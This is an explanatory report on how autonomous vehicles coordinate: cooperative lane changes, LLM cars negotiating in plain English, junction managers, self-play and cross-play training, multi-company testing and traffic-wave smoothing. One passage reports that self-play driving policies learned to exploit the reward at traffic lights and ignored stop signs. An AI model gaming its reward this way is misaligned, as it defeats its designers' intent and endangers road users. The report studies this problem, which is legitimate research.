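In the cooperative runs, a car planning to change lanes sent its target position to the cars around it, which then treated that position as occupied by a virtual car. Cars behind the virtual car slowed down to leave room, and a car just in front of it sped up. These responses grew stronger as the lane-changing car got closer to the vehicle ahead of it. In SAE's terms, this is intent-sharing rather than agreement-seeking.

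| Setting for all cars | Without cooperation (cars per second) | With cooperation (cars per second) | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.245 | 0.330 | 35% |
| Aggressive | 0.277 | 0.393 | 42% |

The University of Cambridge's *Can cars talk to each other?* gives the second improvement as 45%. In both versions, "aggressive" describes how all the cars drove, not just one. The setting let them accelerate twice as hard and made them change lanes for a smaller advantage. Oddly, it also doubled the "politeness" value, which makes a car give more weight to the drivers around it. In a separate test, a person used a joystick to drive one car among ten automated ones. The university says the others gave way and this improved safety, but the paper doesn't measure the effect.

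The 35% is also the more reliable of the two figures. The standard deviation of the traffic flow was 0.211 in the aggressive cooperative run, more than half the average, compared with 0.038 in the normal one. The paper appears to report one run of each kind.

Radio messages may not explain the whole improvement. Hyldmar and colleagues also let the cooperative cars move into tighter gaps by raising the limit on how hard the car behind might have to brake. The study doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. The comparison also leaves out indicators, though many human drivers make room when they see one flashing. Cars that could detect each other's indicators might get part of the benefit without a radio.

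The conditions were also unusually favourable. Every automated car followed the same rules, a motion-capture system measured their positions 100 times a second, and a single workstation planned for all of them. Hyldmar and colleagues noticed no communication delay. The experiment is therefore good evidence that traffic flows better when cars make room for each other, but weaker evidence about whether real cars could do this over a crowded radio channel.

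### Negotiating in plain English

All of these methods require a message format agreed in advance. Ordinary language could be more flexible and might let human drivers join in. *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary language with cars controlled by a large language model. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same main success rates and renames the method from LLM+Debrief to CoopReflect.

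The cars drove through six dangerous situations in a simulator. In three, one vehicle could warn another about something hidden, as when a broken-down truck could tell the car overtaking it about oncoming traffic. In the other three, the cars' plans conflicted as they overtook, merged onto a highway or left it. Every half second of simulated time, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini received a written description of what its car could see and any recent messages. It reasoned step by step, chose a command such as "slow down" and wrote a message.

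The cars learned by debriefing after runs that failed because of poor cooperation:

1. Each car's model reviews a few moments from the run, mostly ones just before a crash or a standstill.
2. One model proposes a strategy for everyone.
3. The others comment on it or revise it.
4. Each model summarizes what to do next time, and the summary becomes part of its instructions.

This changes the instructions but not the model. Training lasted up to 60 runs in each situation. A car succeeded if it reached its destination in time without a collision.

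| Situation | No training, silent | No training, with messages | Best silent training | Debriefing, with messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtaking, hidden traffic | 0% | 4% | 4% | 94% |
| Another car running a red light | 7% | 39% | 7% | 93% |
| Left turn, blocked view | 7% | 14% | 36% | 92% |
| Overtaking, conflicting plans | 7% | 12% | 37% | 96% |
| Highway merge | 0% | 33% | 84% | 93% |
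| Highway exit | 66% | 47% | 67% | 81% |

Messages help most when one car knows something that another can't see, because silent practice can't supply the missing information. They matter much less for merging. Silent cars scored 84% and debriefed cars 93%, but those scores varied by about 23 and 12 points between training attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. In another test, with random starting positions, a silent method did better, at 91% against 76%.

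Badly chosen messages can also make cars perform worse. Three of the methods were tested with and without messages, both for merging and for leaving the highway. In five of these six comparisons, the cars did worse with messages. Cui and colleagues suspect that unhelpful messages acted as noise. The models also had trouble understanding complicated sentences, so the debriefed cars ended up using short commands such as "hold" and "go". These commands are close to a fixed message format, except that people can read them.

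The language model took about 10 seconds to make each decision, so the experiment didn't run in real time. That is far too slow for real driving, because a car at 100 km/h would cover almost 280 metres before each decision, and the merge would be over. Cui and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to imitate the successful runs. It needed about 0.19 seconds per decision in the merge and succeeded in all the dangerous merges. But it was overcautious elsewhere, and when it was safe to overtake the truck, it did so in time in only 14% of runs.

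Even a fast model needs several turns to reach an agreement. Each message takes one half-second step to arrive, so a request, an answer and a confirmation take about 1.5 seconds. That fits within a five-second merge but is three times the limit in the lane-change protocol that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated.

The experiment also made negotiation easier than it would be on the road. A mediator let only one car speak at a time, and the same car always started, so the cars never had to decide who should speak first. The study assumed that cars told the truth, didn't fully account for message delays, and included no human drivers. The cars also practised together with the same underlying model, so the results don't show whether a Waymo and a Zoox could reach an agreement the first time they met, even if both spoke English.

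### A manager or an agreement?

A junction manager receives every request, so it can coordinate many cars at once. Without one, each car has to check its plan against every other car's. Four cars make six pairs, but twelve make 66, and each pair is another chance for a lost message or a disagreement. Agreements between cars are therefore most useful at quiet junctions, where a manager would also be hardest to justify. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) developed an approach without a manager because a manager's equipment would cost too much. *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* finds that such a system keeps many of a manager's benefits when traffic is light or moderate.

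Efficiency and fairness can conflict. Letting cars go in the order they send requests favours those that send them from further away, even though the rule seems fair. It can also hold up a crowded main road for a few cars from a side street. Letting cars go in groups may reduce the total delay, but somebody on the side street has to wait longer.

Dresner and Stone designed the protocol so that the cars' software doesn't depend on how the manager decides. A manager can therefore adopt a different rule, such as giving ambulances priority, without any change to that software. It could also auction the slots, as in *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies*. An auction would help people in a hurry but make those who can't afford to bid wait.

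Fairness is harder to enforce when cars make their own agreements. If one company's cars refuse every request to make room, the other cars may each be refused only once or twice. A manager handles all the requests at its junction, so it could detect the pattern, but a company that ran the manager could favour its own cars.

The manager's main weakness is that every car depends on it. Dresner and Stone rejected using one computer for a whole city partly for this reason, but even a manager for one junction can bring that junction to a halt. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) shows the risk on a small scale. Four half-metre-long cars drove around a figure-eight track while a central scheduler told them when to cross the middle. If one car went into backup mode, the scheduler stopped working and all four cars stopped. This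 happened rarely, usually because of a flat battery. Stopping every car is a sensible precaution in a laboratory, but at a city junction it would let one broken-down car block every road.

Cars that make agreements directly with each other don't have this single point of failure. If one car's radio breaks, the others can still coordinate, as long as they detect the silent car and give it room. Cars could therefore use direct agreements as a backup for a manager that loses power. During the San Francisco power cut, this might have let Waymos that met at a dark signal decide which went first without waiting for remote staff. But they would still have needed to treat the junction as a four-way stop whenever a human driver was there.

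## Can cars be trained for roads full of other driverless cars?

When a Waymo and a Zoox with no radio link between them meet at a traffic signal that is out, they have only their driving policies to rely on, and both policies were trained mostly on human traffic. An obvious remedy is to let them practise with other driverless cars. Simulation can provide as many of these meetings as an operator wants, but the hard part is deciding how the other cars should drive.

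### Practising with copies

The simplest choice is self-play, in which copies of the policy drive the other cars. At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy this way without recordings of human driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users travelling to random destinations on one of eight maps.

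A single neural network controls all the cars. It receives data on nearby lanes and stop lines and on the positions and speeds of other road users, then chooses an action. Reinforcement learning then makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected.

Gigaflow gives each road user its own settings so that the policy learns to deal with different kinds of driver. Some settings determine what the road user is, such as a car, a lorry or a cyclist. Others determine its reward for reaching its destination and its penalties for colliding, running a red light or braking sharply. As a result, some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each road user has access to its own settings but not anyone else's, so it has to be ready for several kinds of driver.

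A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the paper's estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run would cost under $8,000.

The policy beat the best specialized planners on three public benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax), although it hadn't trained on any of them. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Apple's researchers reviewed the 187 and judged that their policy was at fault in five. In the rest, another simulated car made the crash unavoidable, for example by swerving into the policy's car, or the scene began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian.

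When driving among copies of itself, the policy went over 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that American drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, but the two figures aren't comparable. The researchers ran this test with less random noise in the simulation and set every road user to prioritize safety. The result is good evidence that copies of one policy can drive safely together when they are all careful, but it is little help in predicting how the policy would do with another company's cars.

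Later work has had trouble matching these results. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method on the map of a real city where they hope to deploy their policies, but the policies fell short of Gigaflow's. The policies learned to exploit the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Self-play won't necessarily produce a traffic rule that the reward leaves out.

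Practising with copies of itself may not improve a policy's ordinary driving much either. *DriveZero* (2026) compares training a policy to drive one car with self-play, in which the policy also drives up to ten of the other cars. The two versions had similar average scores over six simulated tests, even though the self-play version trained for twice as many updates.

Gigaflow also gives the policy the positions of other vehicles directly, whereas a real car has to estimate them from sensor data. Two later papers, *Pictura* (2026) and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), take self-play towards perspective views and end-to-end driving.

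### How copies settle on a private convention

On the narrow street from earlier, two oncoming cars get past each other if both keep to their right or both keep to their left. If no law specifies a side and the copies currently keep right with probability *r*, a car succeeds with probability *r* by keeping right and 1 − *r* by keeping left.

At the start of training, *r* is close to one half. If chance pushes it to 0.52, keeping right pays slightly better, so training makes the cars keep right more often. That makes keeping right pay better still, and *r* climbs towards 1. In another training run, chance may push *r* to 0.48, and those cars end up always keeping left. Both runs look like complete successes until someone pairs the resulting policies:

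| | Meets a car that keeps left | Meets a car that keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Car that keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Car that keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal shows self-play and the other two cells show cross-play. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* defines the self-play–cross-play gap as the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. Here the gap is 1, the largest possible.

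More training doesn't help, because each policy already gets a perfect score in its own world. Gigaflow's random settings might not help either, because they produce bold and timid drivers who could all still keep right.

### Are self-play drivers worse with strangers?

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents the best test of this in driving so far, BehaviorBench, which is built from Waymo's public recordings. In each scene, the policy under test drives one car, and the other vehicles behave as one of eight kinds of traffic. The car gets zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise it earns points for smooth, well-positioned driving, and a perfect score is 100.

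The table shows some results for 1,000 scenes chosen because they involve a lot of interaction. The aggressive and cautious traffic both come from one policy with adjustable settings, similar to Gigaflow's.

| Tested policy | Self-play traffic | Intelligent Driver Model | Replayed humans | Aggressive traffic | Cautious traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 | 58.4 | 44.3 |
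| Imitation of humans | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 | 34.9 | 21.5 |
| Rule-based | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| Rule-based with self-play backup | 59.4 | 48.5 | 41.7 | 64.0 | 47.6 |

The self-play policy scores highest in self-play traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it has overfitted to the traffic it trained with, but these scores alone don't prove that, because self-play traffic is probably just easier to get past. The rule-based planner never trained with self-play traffic, but its score still falls by 29% when replayed humans replace that traffic, compared with 35% for the self-play policy.

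The collision rates are more convincing. The self-play policy caused almost no collisions with copies of itself at any point in training. With cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, it caused collisions at about ten times that rate, and the rate didn't fall steadily over 100 billion steps of experience. A more detailed reward widened the gap.

The last two columns matter more for robotaxis. Every policy did worse in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic, and the rule-based planner's score fell by half. Distelzweig and colleagues found that yielding cars blocked this planner's way, much like when two cautious cars wait for each other. The policy that imitates humans also collided more often in cautious traffic, and they suspect it misjudges cars that yield. This is some of the most direct evidence that learning from people can prepare a car badly for driving among more cautious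 machines.

The benchmark is still only a simulation, with no traffic lights or stop signs, and nobody has checked whether its cautious cars drive like any company's robotaxis. Slow traffic can also keep a car from reaching its goal in a short scene, even when there is no standoff.

### Staying close to human driving

If self-play picks conventions by chance, a small amount of human data can tip the balance. The usual method is to train the policy to maximize

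self-play reward − λ × *D*(human model ‖ policy)

The human model comes from behavior cloning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* is large when the policy almost never does something the human model often does, and the weight λ sets how closely the policy must follow human behavior.

Suppose that people in the narrow street keep right 95% of the time. A policy that keeps right 99% of the time has a divergence of about 0.04, while one that keeps left 99% of the time has a divergence of about 4.2. Each policy succeeds in 98% of meetings with copies of itself. If λ is 0.08, the penalty is about 0.003 for keeping right and 0.33 for keeping left, so training now strongly favors keeping right, as people do.

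Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied this idea to driving in 2024, in a method that *SPACeR* (2025) calls Human-Regularized PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning). Their slow simulator limited training to 200 scenes. *SPACeR* replaces the small set of demonstrations with a large model of human driving that rewards the policy for human-like actions. The paper claims its method is the first of this kind to compete with the best imitation policies.

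*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a 2026 study by a team including Cornelisse and Vinitsky, measures how much human data the method needs. The policy gained about 63 years of simulated experience in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. It received a reward of +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions with replayed humans | Left the road among replayed humans |
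| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Training with 30 minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions with replayed humans by two thirds. An imitation policy trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%, more than double the rate with 30 minutes of data. But the cars trained with human data also left the road more often, so their total failure rate (the sum of the last two columns) fell much less, from about 2.7% without human data to 2.1% with it.

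Human data also reduced collisions among the copies, from 1% to 0.2%. So staying close to human driving doesn't have to make driverless cars worse at dealing with each other. But all these copies shared the same human model, so the result doesn't show how they would handle driverless cars that aren't copies of them.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* comes closer, with the cross-play tests mentioned earlier. Its method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that imitates drivers in one city, then adapts it to another through self-play on the new city's map. The same kind of penalty keeps the adapted policy close to the original. Adapting a Boston policy to Singapore raised its success rate there from 42% to over 90%. The researchers paired versions trained from five random seeds in every combination. For all three pairs of cities, average success in cross-play was within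 half a percentage point of self-play at every stage they tested.

The researchers attribute the five versions' compatibility to the imitation policy and the penalty. That is plausible, but the cross-play tables cover only policies trained this way. Self-play from scratch reached 99% success in Singapore, though with less human-like driving. Pairing several of those policies would have shown whether the human data was responsible for the compatibility. The adapted policies also succeeded less often among replayed humans than among copies. The researchers attribute this to a loss of shared conventions, but it may also be because replayed cars can't make room for anyone.

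Several companies could use data on human driving as a common reference. If Waymo and Zoox both train their cars to stay close to the way people drive in San Francisco, the cars should agree wherever people there have a clear convention. The method helps less where people have no convention, or where they rely on one driver being bolder than the other. At a double-parked van, people may work out who goes first with a wave or because somebody loses patience, but a policy that stays close to their average behavior won't reproduce either.

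### Watching the locals

Lerer and Peysakhovich had earlier proposed a way for a newcomer to join a group that already has conventions. The newcomer practises with copies of itself and is also trained to match a few actions it has observed in the group. In small simulated games, including one about traffic, this made it much more likely to adopt the group's convention.

A few observations can be enough because the car only has to learn which of several workable conventions other drivers follow. If 95% of drivers on a street keep right, a car that copies one of them will pick the correct side 95% of the time, and a car that follows the majority of five will pick it 99.9% of the time. The car can then learn through self-play how to steer and brake while keeping to that side.

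An operator could treat another company's fleet as the group to copy, using its own recordings of encounters between the two fleets. This works well if the other fleet's behavior stays the same. If both companies do it at once, each may copy the convention the other has just abandoned, as in the retraining cycle described earlier. To avoid this, one company has to keep its convention, or both have to agree on which one to copy.

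### Removing arbitrary choices

Other-Play, by Hu, Lerer and colleagues, doesn't need any observations. It trains a policy not to rely on choices that could just as well have gone the other way. Let *J*(π, ρ) be the average score when policy π meets policy ρ. Ordinary self-play maximizes *J*(π, π), while Other-Play maximizes

the average of *J*(π, φ(π)) over every φ

where each φ relabels the situation without changing the problem. In the narrow street, one φ leaves everything alone and the other swaps left and right. A car that always keeps right therefore meets a car that keeps right half the time and one that keeps left the other half, so its score is only 0.5.

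Suppose the street also has a single lay-by, and the cars can get past each other if the one nearer to it pulls in. This takes longer, so it scores 0.8 instead of 1. Cars trained by self-play would keep left or keep right, because either scores 1 among copies. Cars trained by Other-Play would use the lay-by, because swapping left and right doesn't change which car is nearer to it. If two companies both used Other-Play, their cars would make the same choice without the companies speaking to each other, and would score 0.8 every time.

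In the card game Hanabi, agents trained with Other-Play coordinated much better with separately trained partners. Roads are harder because the designer must specify which situations count as equivalent. Two sides of a street are rarely exact mirror images, and if the software treats a small difference as meaningful, cars can again learn to depend on an arbitrary choice.

Every company also has to use the method, and two companies may program it differently. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* proposes a test for this, in which separate implementations of one algorithm each train several policies. The evaluator then pairs policies across implementations as well as across seeds. This models two companies better than NOMAD's five seeds do, but it would still be too easy, because real companies haven't agreed on an algorithm.

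Companies have an easier task in one respect. *Expected Return Symmetries* notes that this kind of research assumes the partners have no data on each other's behavior, but Waymo's cars can record how a Zoox drives whenever they meet one.

### Practising with varied partners

Another approach is to train with many different partners and maximize the average score:

the average of *J*(π, ρ) over every partner ρ in a chosen population

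Gigaflow does a version of this, since its population includes every combination of settings. Its results on three benchmarks with different kinds of traffic suggest that variety helps. Distelzweig and colleagues call the approach highly effective, but point out that it needs enormous amounts of simulated driving and that someone still has to choose the range of settings. They trained a policy with varied settings, but used it mainly as traffic and left it out of their main comparison of tested policies, so that comparison can't show how much of the gap variety would close.

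The population also has to include copies of the policy being trained. If it contains only cars that keep left and cars that keep right, the best policy is to wait briefly, see which side the other car takes, and keep to the matching side. But when two cars with this policy meet, each waits for the other to choose. Even with copies in the population, the policy still needs some way to break the tie.

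A car can't train with software that another company hasn't written yet, but a different kind of planner can reduce this problem. Distelzweig and colleagues built one that follows simple rules, such as keeping its lane and a safe gap, and uses the self-play policy only when none of its rule-based plans would work. Before using one of that policy's actions, it checks where the action would lead over the next second. This planner was the best in seven of the eight kinds of traffic in the interactive scenes and nearly tied for best in the eighth. Its scores still varied from about 42 to 64 depending on the traffic.

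### Caring about the other car's delay

All the self-play studies above reward each car for its own trip. A car loses reward for colliding with another car, but not for making it wait. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) instead trained cars to take into account the interests of other vehicles, including those driven by humans. The cars learned in simulated motorway merges and exits. Each chose its own actions from what it could observe, and a separate safety check ruled out the riskiest actions.

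In its simplest form, such a reward is

own reward + *w* × the other vehicles' reward

where *w* sets how much the car cares. Suppose that Car L would lose one second by slowing down, while Car M would lose eight by missing its gap. A selfish L keeps its speed. With a weight of *w*, L makes room if 8*w* is greater than 1, so even a small concern for others (anything above 0.125) is enough.

Valiente and colleagues conclude that social coordination matters more when the human drivers are more aggressive. In one of their examples, a merging car depends on a human driver to slow down if the driverless cars around it are selfish. Driverless cars that take the merging car's interests into account can open a gap for it themselves.

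They describe planning for traffic with only driverless cars as "relatively easy to achieve". That holds if the cars can coordinate openly, but concern for others doesn't by itself settle who goes first. If each car in the merge example from the first section cares about the other as much as itself, an outcome in which exactly one car goes is worth 3 to both, a double go −20, and a double wait 0. The two outcomes in which one car goes are equally good, so the cars still have no basis for choosing between them. If each car goes with probability *q*, going is worth 3 − 23*q* and waiting is worth 3*q*. These are equal at *q* = 3/26, or about 12%, compared with 15% for selfish cars. Two considerate cars that can't tell whose turn it is therefore both wait 78% of the time, instead of 72%, because each also counts the harm a collision would do to the other.

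Setting the weight is also a commercial decision. A company whose cars are designed to reduce everyone's delay will give its passengers slower trips when it shares the road with fleets designed to reduce only their own. Unless every company has to use a similar weight, each has a reason to set its own a little lower than its rivals'.

### A test with several companies' cars

These methods have mostly been tested with copies of themselves, replayed human driving or partners from the same laboratory. A more direct test would pair policies from several developers, each with itself and with every other. Every pair would face the same merges, narrow streets, double-parked vans and failed traffic lights, with each policy taking both roles. The tester would then repeat the tests with different shares of driverless cars in traffic, because a policy may cope with one unfamiliar car but not six.

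The score would need to include at least collisions, deadlocks and delay. A test that counted only collisions would favour cars that never move. The gap between self-play and cross-play isn't enough either, because policies that all wait forever would have a gap of zero.

Computing power shouldn't be the main obstacle. Five developers make 15 pairings, including each with itself, and testing each pairing at four different shares of driverless cars in traffic makes 60 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that a combination has fewer than one collision in 10,000 meetings takes about 30,000 meetings without a collision, or 1.8 million for all 60 combinations. At ten seconds each, these would take 5,000 hours on one computer running in real time, or five hours on 1,000 computers. The tester would have to choose scenes in which driverless cars meet, because they would rarely meet by chance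 when their share of traffic is low.

No public benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to do all of this, but several do parts of it.

| Test | Which policies meet | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BehaviorBench | One tested car and eight kinds of traffic | Several companies' cars; different driverless shares |
| NOMAD's cross-play | Five versions from one method | Separate developers |
| EVITA | Several cars in one scene, using Baidu's Apollo or the FrenetiX planner | A score for every pair of developers |
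| STCLocker | Several automated cars, with two types of driving system | Different driverless shares |
| CoSafe | Seven driving systems, including different ones in the same scene | A score for each pair, without outside help |

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, a paper by EVITA's developers, shows why it matters to test several automated cars in one scene. An automated car avoids a collision with a car that follows a script, so its software would pass a test with scripted traffic. But when the same software drives both cars from the same starting positions to the same destinations, they collide.

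*STCLocker* looks for deadlocks by drawing an arrow from each car to the car it is waiting for. If the arrows form a loop, none of the cars can go first. Both types of driving system that *STCLocker* tested had significant trouble cooperating when there was a risk of deadlock.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSafe*, come closest to testing cars from different companies together. They tested a roadside computer that takes over when the cars' plans conflict, using seven research driving systems on InterDrive, a benchmark with several automated cars per scene. In some scenes, the cars used different systems. The computer raised the average driving score by 70% and cut safety violations by 88%, which suggests that the systems left many conflicts unresolved on their own. Wang and colleagues say that it also remained effective when the cars ran different systems. They point out that making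 each car safe separately can turn a collision into a deadlock.

Their method treats each driving system as a black box and uses only its inputs and outputs, including the path it plans. A test between companies could work similarly. Waymo and Zoox would each run their software on their own computers, receive a description of the simulated scene at every step, and send back only their car's next movement, so neither would have to hand over its policy.

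Companies still have several likely reasons not to take part. A rival could learn a lot about a policy by watching its responses in thousands of chosen situations. Bad results could hurt a company in court or with regulators. Each company's software is also built to use data from its own sensors and maps, so the companies would need either a realistic simulation for each car or a common format that skips perception. A policy changes with every update, so the results would soon be out of date unless the companies repeated the test before each major release.

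## What happens to traffic as the driverless share grows?

Traffic can still be slow even if every pair of cars handles a merge well. Driverless cars also affect the traffic around them through how closely they follow, how smoothly they brake and which routes they choose. These effects depend on how companies program the cars as well as on how many there are, so traffic won't necessarily improve steadily as the driverless share grows.

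### How many cars fit through a lane

A lane's flow is the number of vehicles that pass a fixed point in an hour. Suppose each car is *L* metres long and follows at a distance of *s* metres plus whatever it covers in *T* seconds. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the flow is

3,600 / (*T* + (*L* + *s*)/*v*)

If *L* is 5 metres, *s* is 2 metres and the cars travel at 100 km/h, the second term in the brackets is only about 0.25 seconds, so the flow depends mostly on the time gap *T*. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a production cruise control with three time-gap settings of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. These would allow flows of about 2,480, 2,050 and 1,600 vehicles an hour.

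Now suppose that human drivers keep a gap of 1.5 seconds and that one of two kinds of driverless car joins them. Cautious cars always keep 2 seconds. Connected cars keep 0.6 seconds behind each other, because they get early warning of braking by radio, but 2 seconds behind anyone else. If the vehicles mix at random, the lane can carry this many an hour:

| Driverless share | With cautious cars | With connected cars |
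| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2,050 | 2,050 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 2,010 |
| 25% | 1,920 | 2,010 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 2,180 |
| 75% | 1,690 | 2,690 |
| 100% | 1,600 | 4,230 |

Cautious driverless cars lower road capacity whatever their share of traffic. Connected cars also lower it until they make up about 36% of traffic, because until then they mostly follow human drivers. Above that share, capacity rises quickly. A city that judged connected cars by their effect at 10% or 25% would therefore underestimate what they could do at 75%.

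The figure of 4,230 is optimistic. At 100 km/h, the connected cars would be less than 19 metres apart. As with the platoon of lorries described earlier, gaps that short are safe only if the brakes are well matched or the cars keep receiving each other's messages.

The formula also leaves out the effect of longer gaps on string stability. Longer gaps make it easier to keep a line of cars string stable, so cautious cars could lower a lane's maximum flow and still prevent some traffic jams. The formula also describes a lane without junctions, so it is less useful for the city streets where robotaxis do most of their driving.

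### One controlled car on a ring road

Dense traffic can develop stop-and-go waves, in which cars repeatedly slow down and speed up although nothing is blocking the road. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested whether one car could remove these waves. They put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around and told the drivers to follow the car ahead without falling behind. Waves appeared in every run. One car then changed how it drove, while the others drove as before.

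The controlled car was meant to travel at the average speed of the traffic. It let a gap open when the car ahead sped up, and used up that gap instead of braking when the car ahead slowed down. Its driver steered throughout, so it wasn't driverless.

| Experiment | Who controlled the speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Software, with a target speed from the researchers | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
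| B | A trained person, with a target speed from the researchers | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| C | Software that worked out its own target speed | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

The figures cover all the cars on the track, so one car in about 20 made a large difference to everyone's fuel use. Experiment B shows that smoothing waves doesn't require automation, although few people would drive this way for long.

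The controlled car's target speed mattered a lot. At 6.5 metres per second in Experiment A, the flow was slightly lower than with no control. At 7.5, the best setting, the waves almost disappeared. At 8.0, less than 2 km/h faster, the target was higher than the speed of the traffic, so the car kept having to slow down and brought the waves back.

The table compares the first period with waves to the best period with control, which makes the results look better. When the researchers returned to 7.5 metres per second later in Experiment A, the fuel saving was 32% and the gain in flow 6%. The highest flow of the run came after they had switched the control off, so some of the increase may have come from drivers getting used to the track. The savings in fuel and braking are more convincing, because fuel use and braking both rose again when the control ended.

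Waves are also easier to control on a ring, because a wave that gets past the controlled car soon comes round to it again, whereas on an open road the car gets only one chance. Drivers on the track also couldn't change lanes into the gap ahead of the controlled car. The experiment is good evidence that one car can calm the traffic behind it, but it can't show how far that effect would reach on a motorway.

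### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers called the CIRCLES consortium tried the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. It put 100 Nissans, Toyotas and Cadillacs with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour. These cars weren't driverless either, because the software controlled only their speed.

Lee and colleagues describe a system with two layers. A central server combined speed reports from the test cars with commercial traffic data about three minutes old, then sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. Software in the car decided how closely to follow that target. In 97 of the 100 cars, this software was a policy trained by reinforcement learning that changed the speed and gap settings of the ordinary cruise control, in some cars by electronically pressing the buttons on the steering wheel.

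The policy learned in a single-lane simulation built on about nine hours of recorded driving on the same road. Its reward favoured gentle acceleration, low fuel use and staying close to the target speed. The team compared two versions of the server software and 12 versions of the car software in simulated waves, bottlenecks and free-flowing traffic. It wanted to save fuel in waves without reducing flow, and to increase flow at bottlenecks. A version that does well on one measure may do badly on another, so companies that all want "smoother traffic" may program their cars differently.

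The clearest published result from the road comes from one of the other three cars, a Toyota that drove in one of the four lanes for part of a single morning (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023, *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*). At each moment, its software calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. One would keep the car safe if the vehicle ahead braked hard, one would move it towards its target speed, and one was based on a prediction of what the vehicle ahead would do. Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding traffic.

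Over the 1.4 kilometres behind the Toyota, the variance in speed was 50% lower than in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and the waves began to return about 600 metres back. The reduction on the open road was smaller than on the ring road, where variance had fallen by 75% to 96%.

The comparison assumes that traffic behind the car would otherwise have been as uneven as traffic in front. That is reasonable on average, but waves also form and fade on their own, so a result from one car on one morning could be due to chance. Many more runs, including some with the control switched off, would show how much of the 50% came from the car.

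The 600 metres also gives a rough idea of how many such cars a road would need. If vehicles in a lane are 30 metres apart from front to front, 600 metres holds 20 of them. With controlled cars spread at random, this is the chance that a car has none among the 20 vehicles ahead of it:

| Controlled share | No controlled car among the 20 ahead |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |

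Hayat and colleagues expected the test cars to make up only 1–3% of traffic, so most drivers on the road probably had no controlled car close enough ahead to help them. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, the project's own page, says the test demonstrated smoothing with test cars at about 5% of traffic. Vanderbilt University's *Real World Research* (2023) reported preliminary results in which one car influenced up to 20 around it. The figure of 20 cars fits well with the 600 metres, but the 5% is hard to reconcile with the expected share unless the test cars were bunched together.

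Fuel savings are less certain than smoother speeds. The project aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), but its evaluation relies heavily on models that estimate fuel use from each vehicle's movements, whereas every car on the ring road had a device that recorded its fuel use. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) used nine weeks of weekday morning traffic on the same motorway to estimate how much pollution smoothing could prevent. This covers far more traffic than one car's drive, but the study did not measure the effect of controlled cars.

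### Cars that learn their routes together

Driverless cars also affect traffic by choosing which roads to use. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated several cars learning their routes at the same time. They used one very small network with two routes to the same place. Route 0 is shorter, but its traffic has to give way to traffic from Route 1.

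In the simulation, 22 drivers make the same trip every day. If they all take Route 0, the average trip lasts 53 seconds, and if they all take Route 1, it lasts 66. Both patterns are stable because nobody can save time by switching routes alone. After 200 simulated days, 10 of the drivers switch to driverless cars that learn from their own travel times, while the other 12 keep to their usual route.

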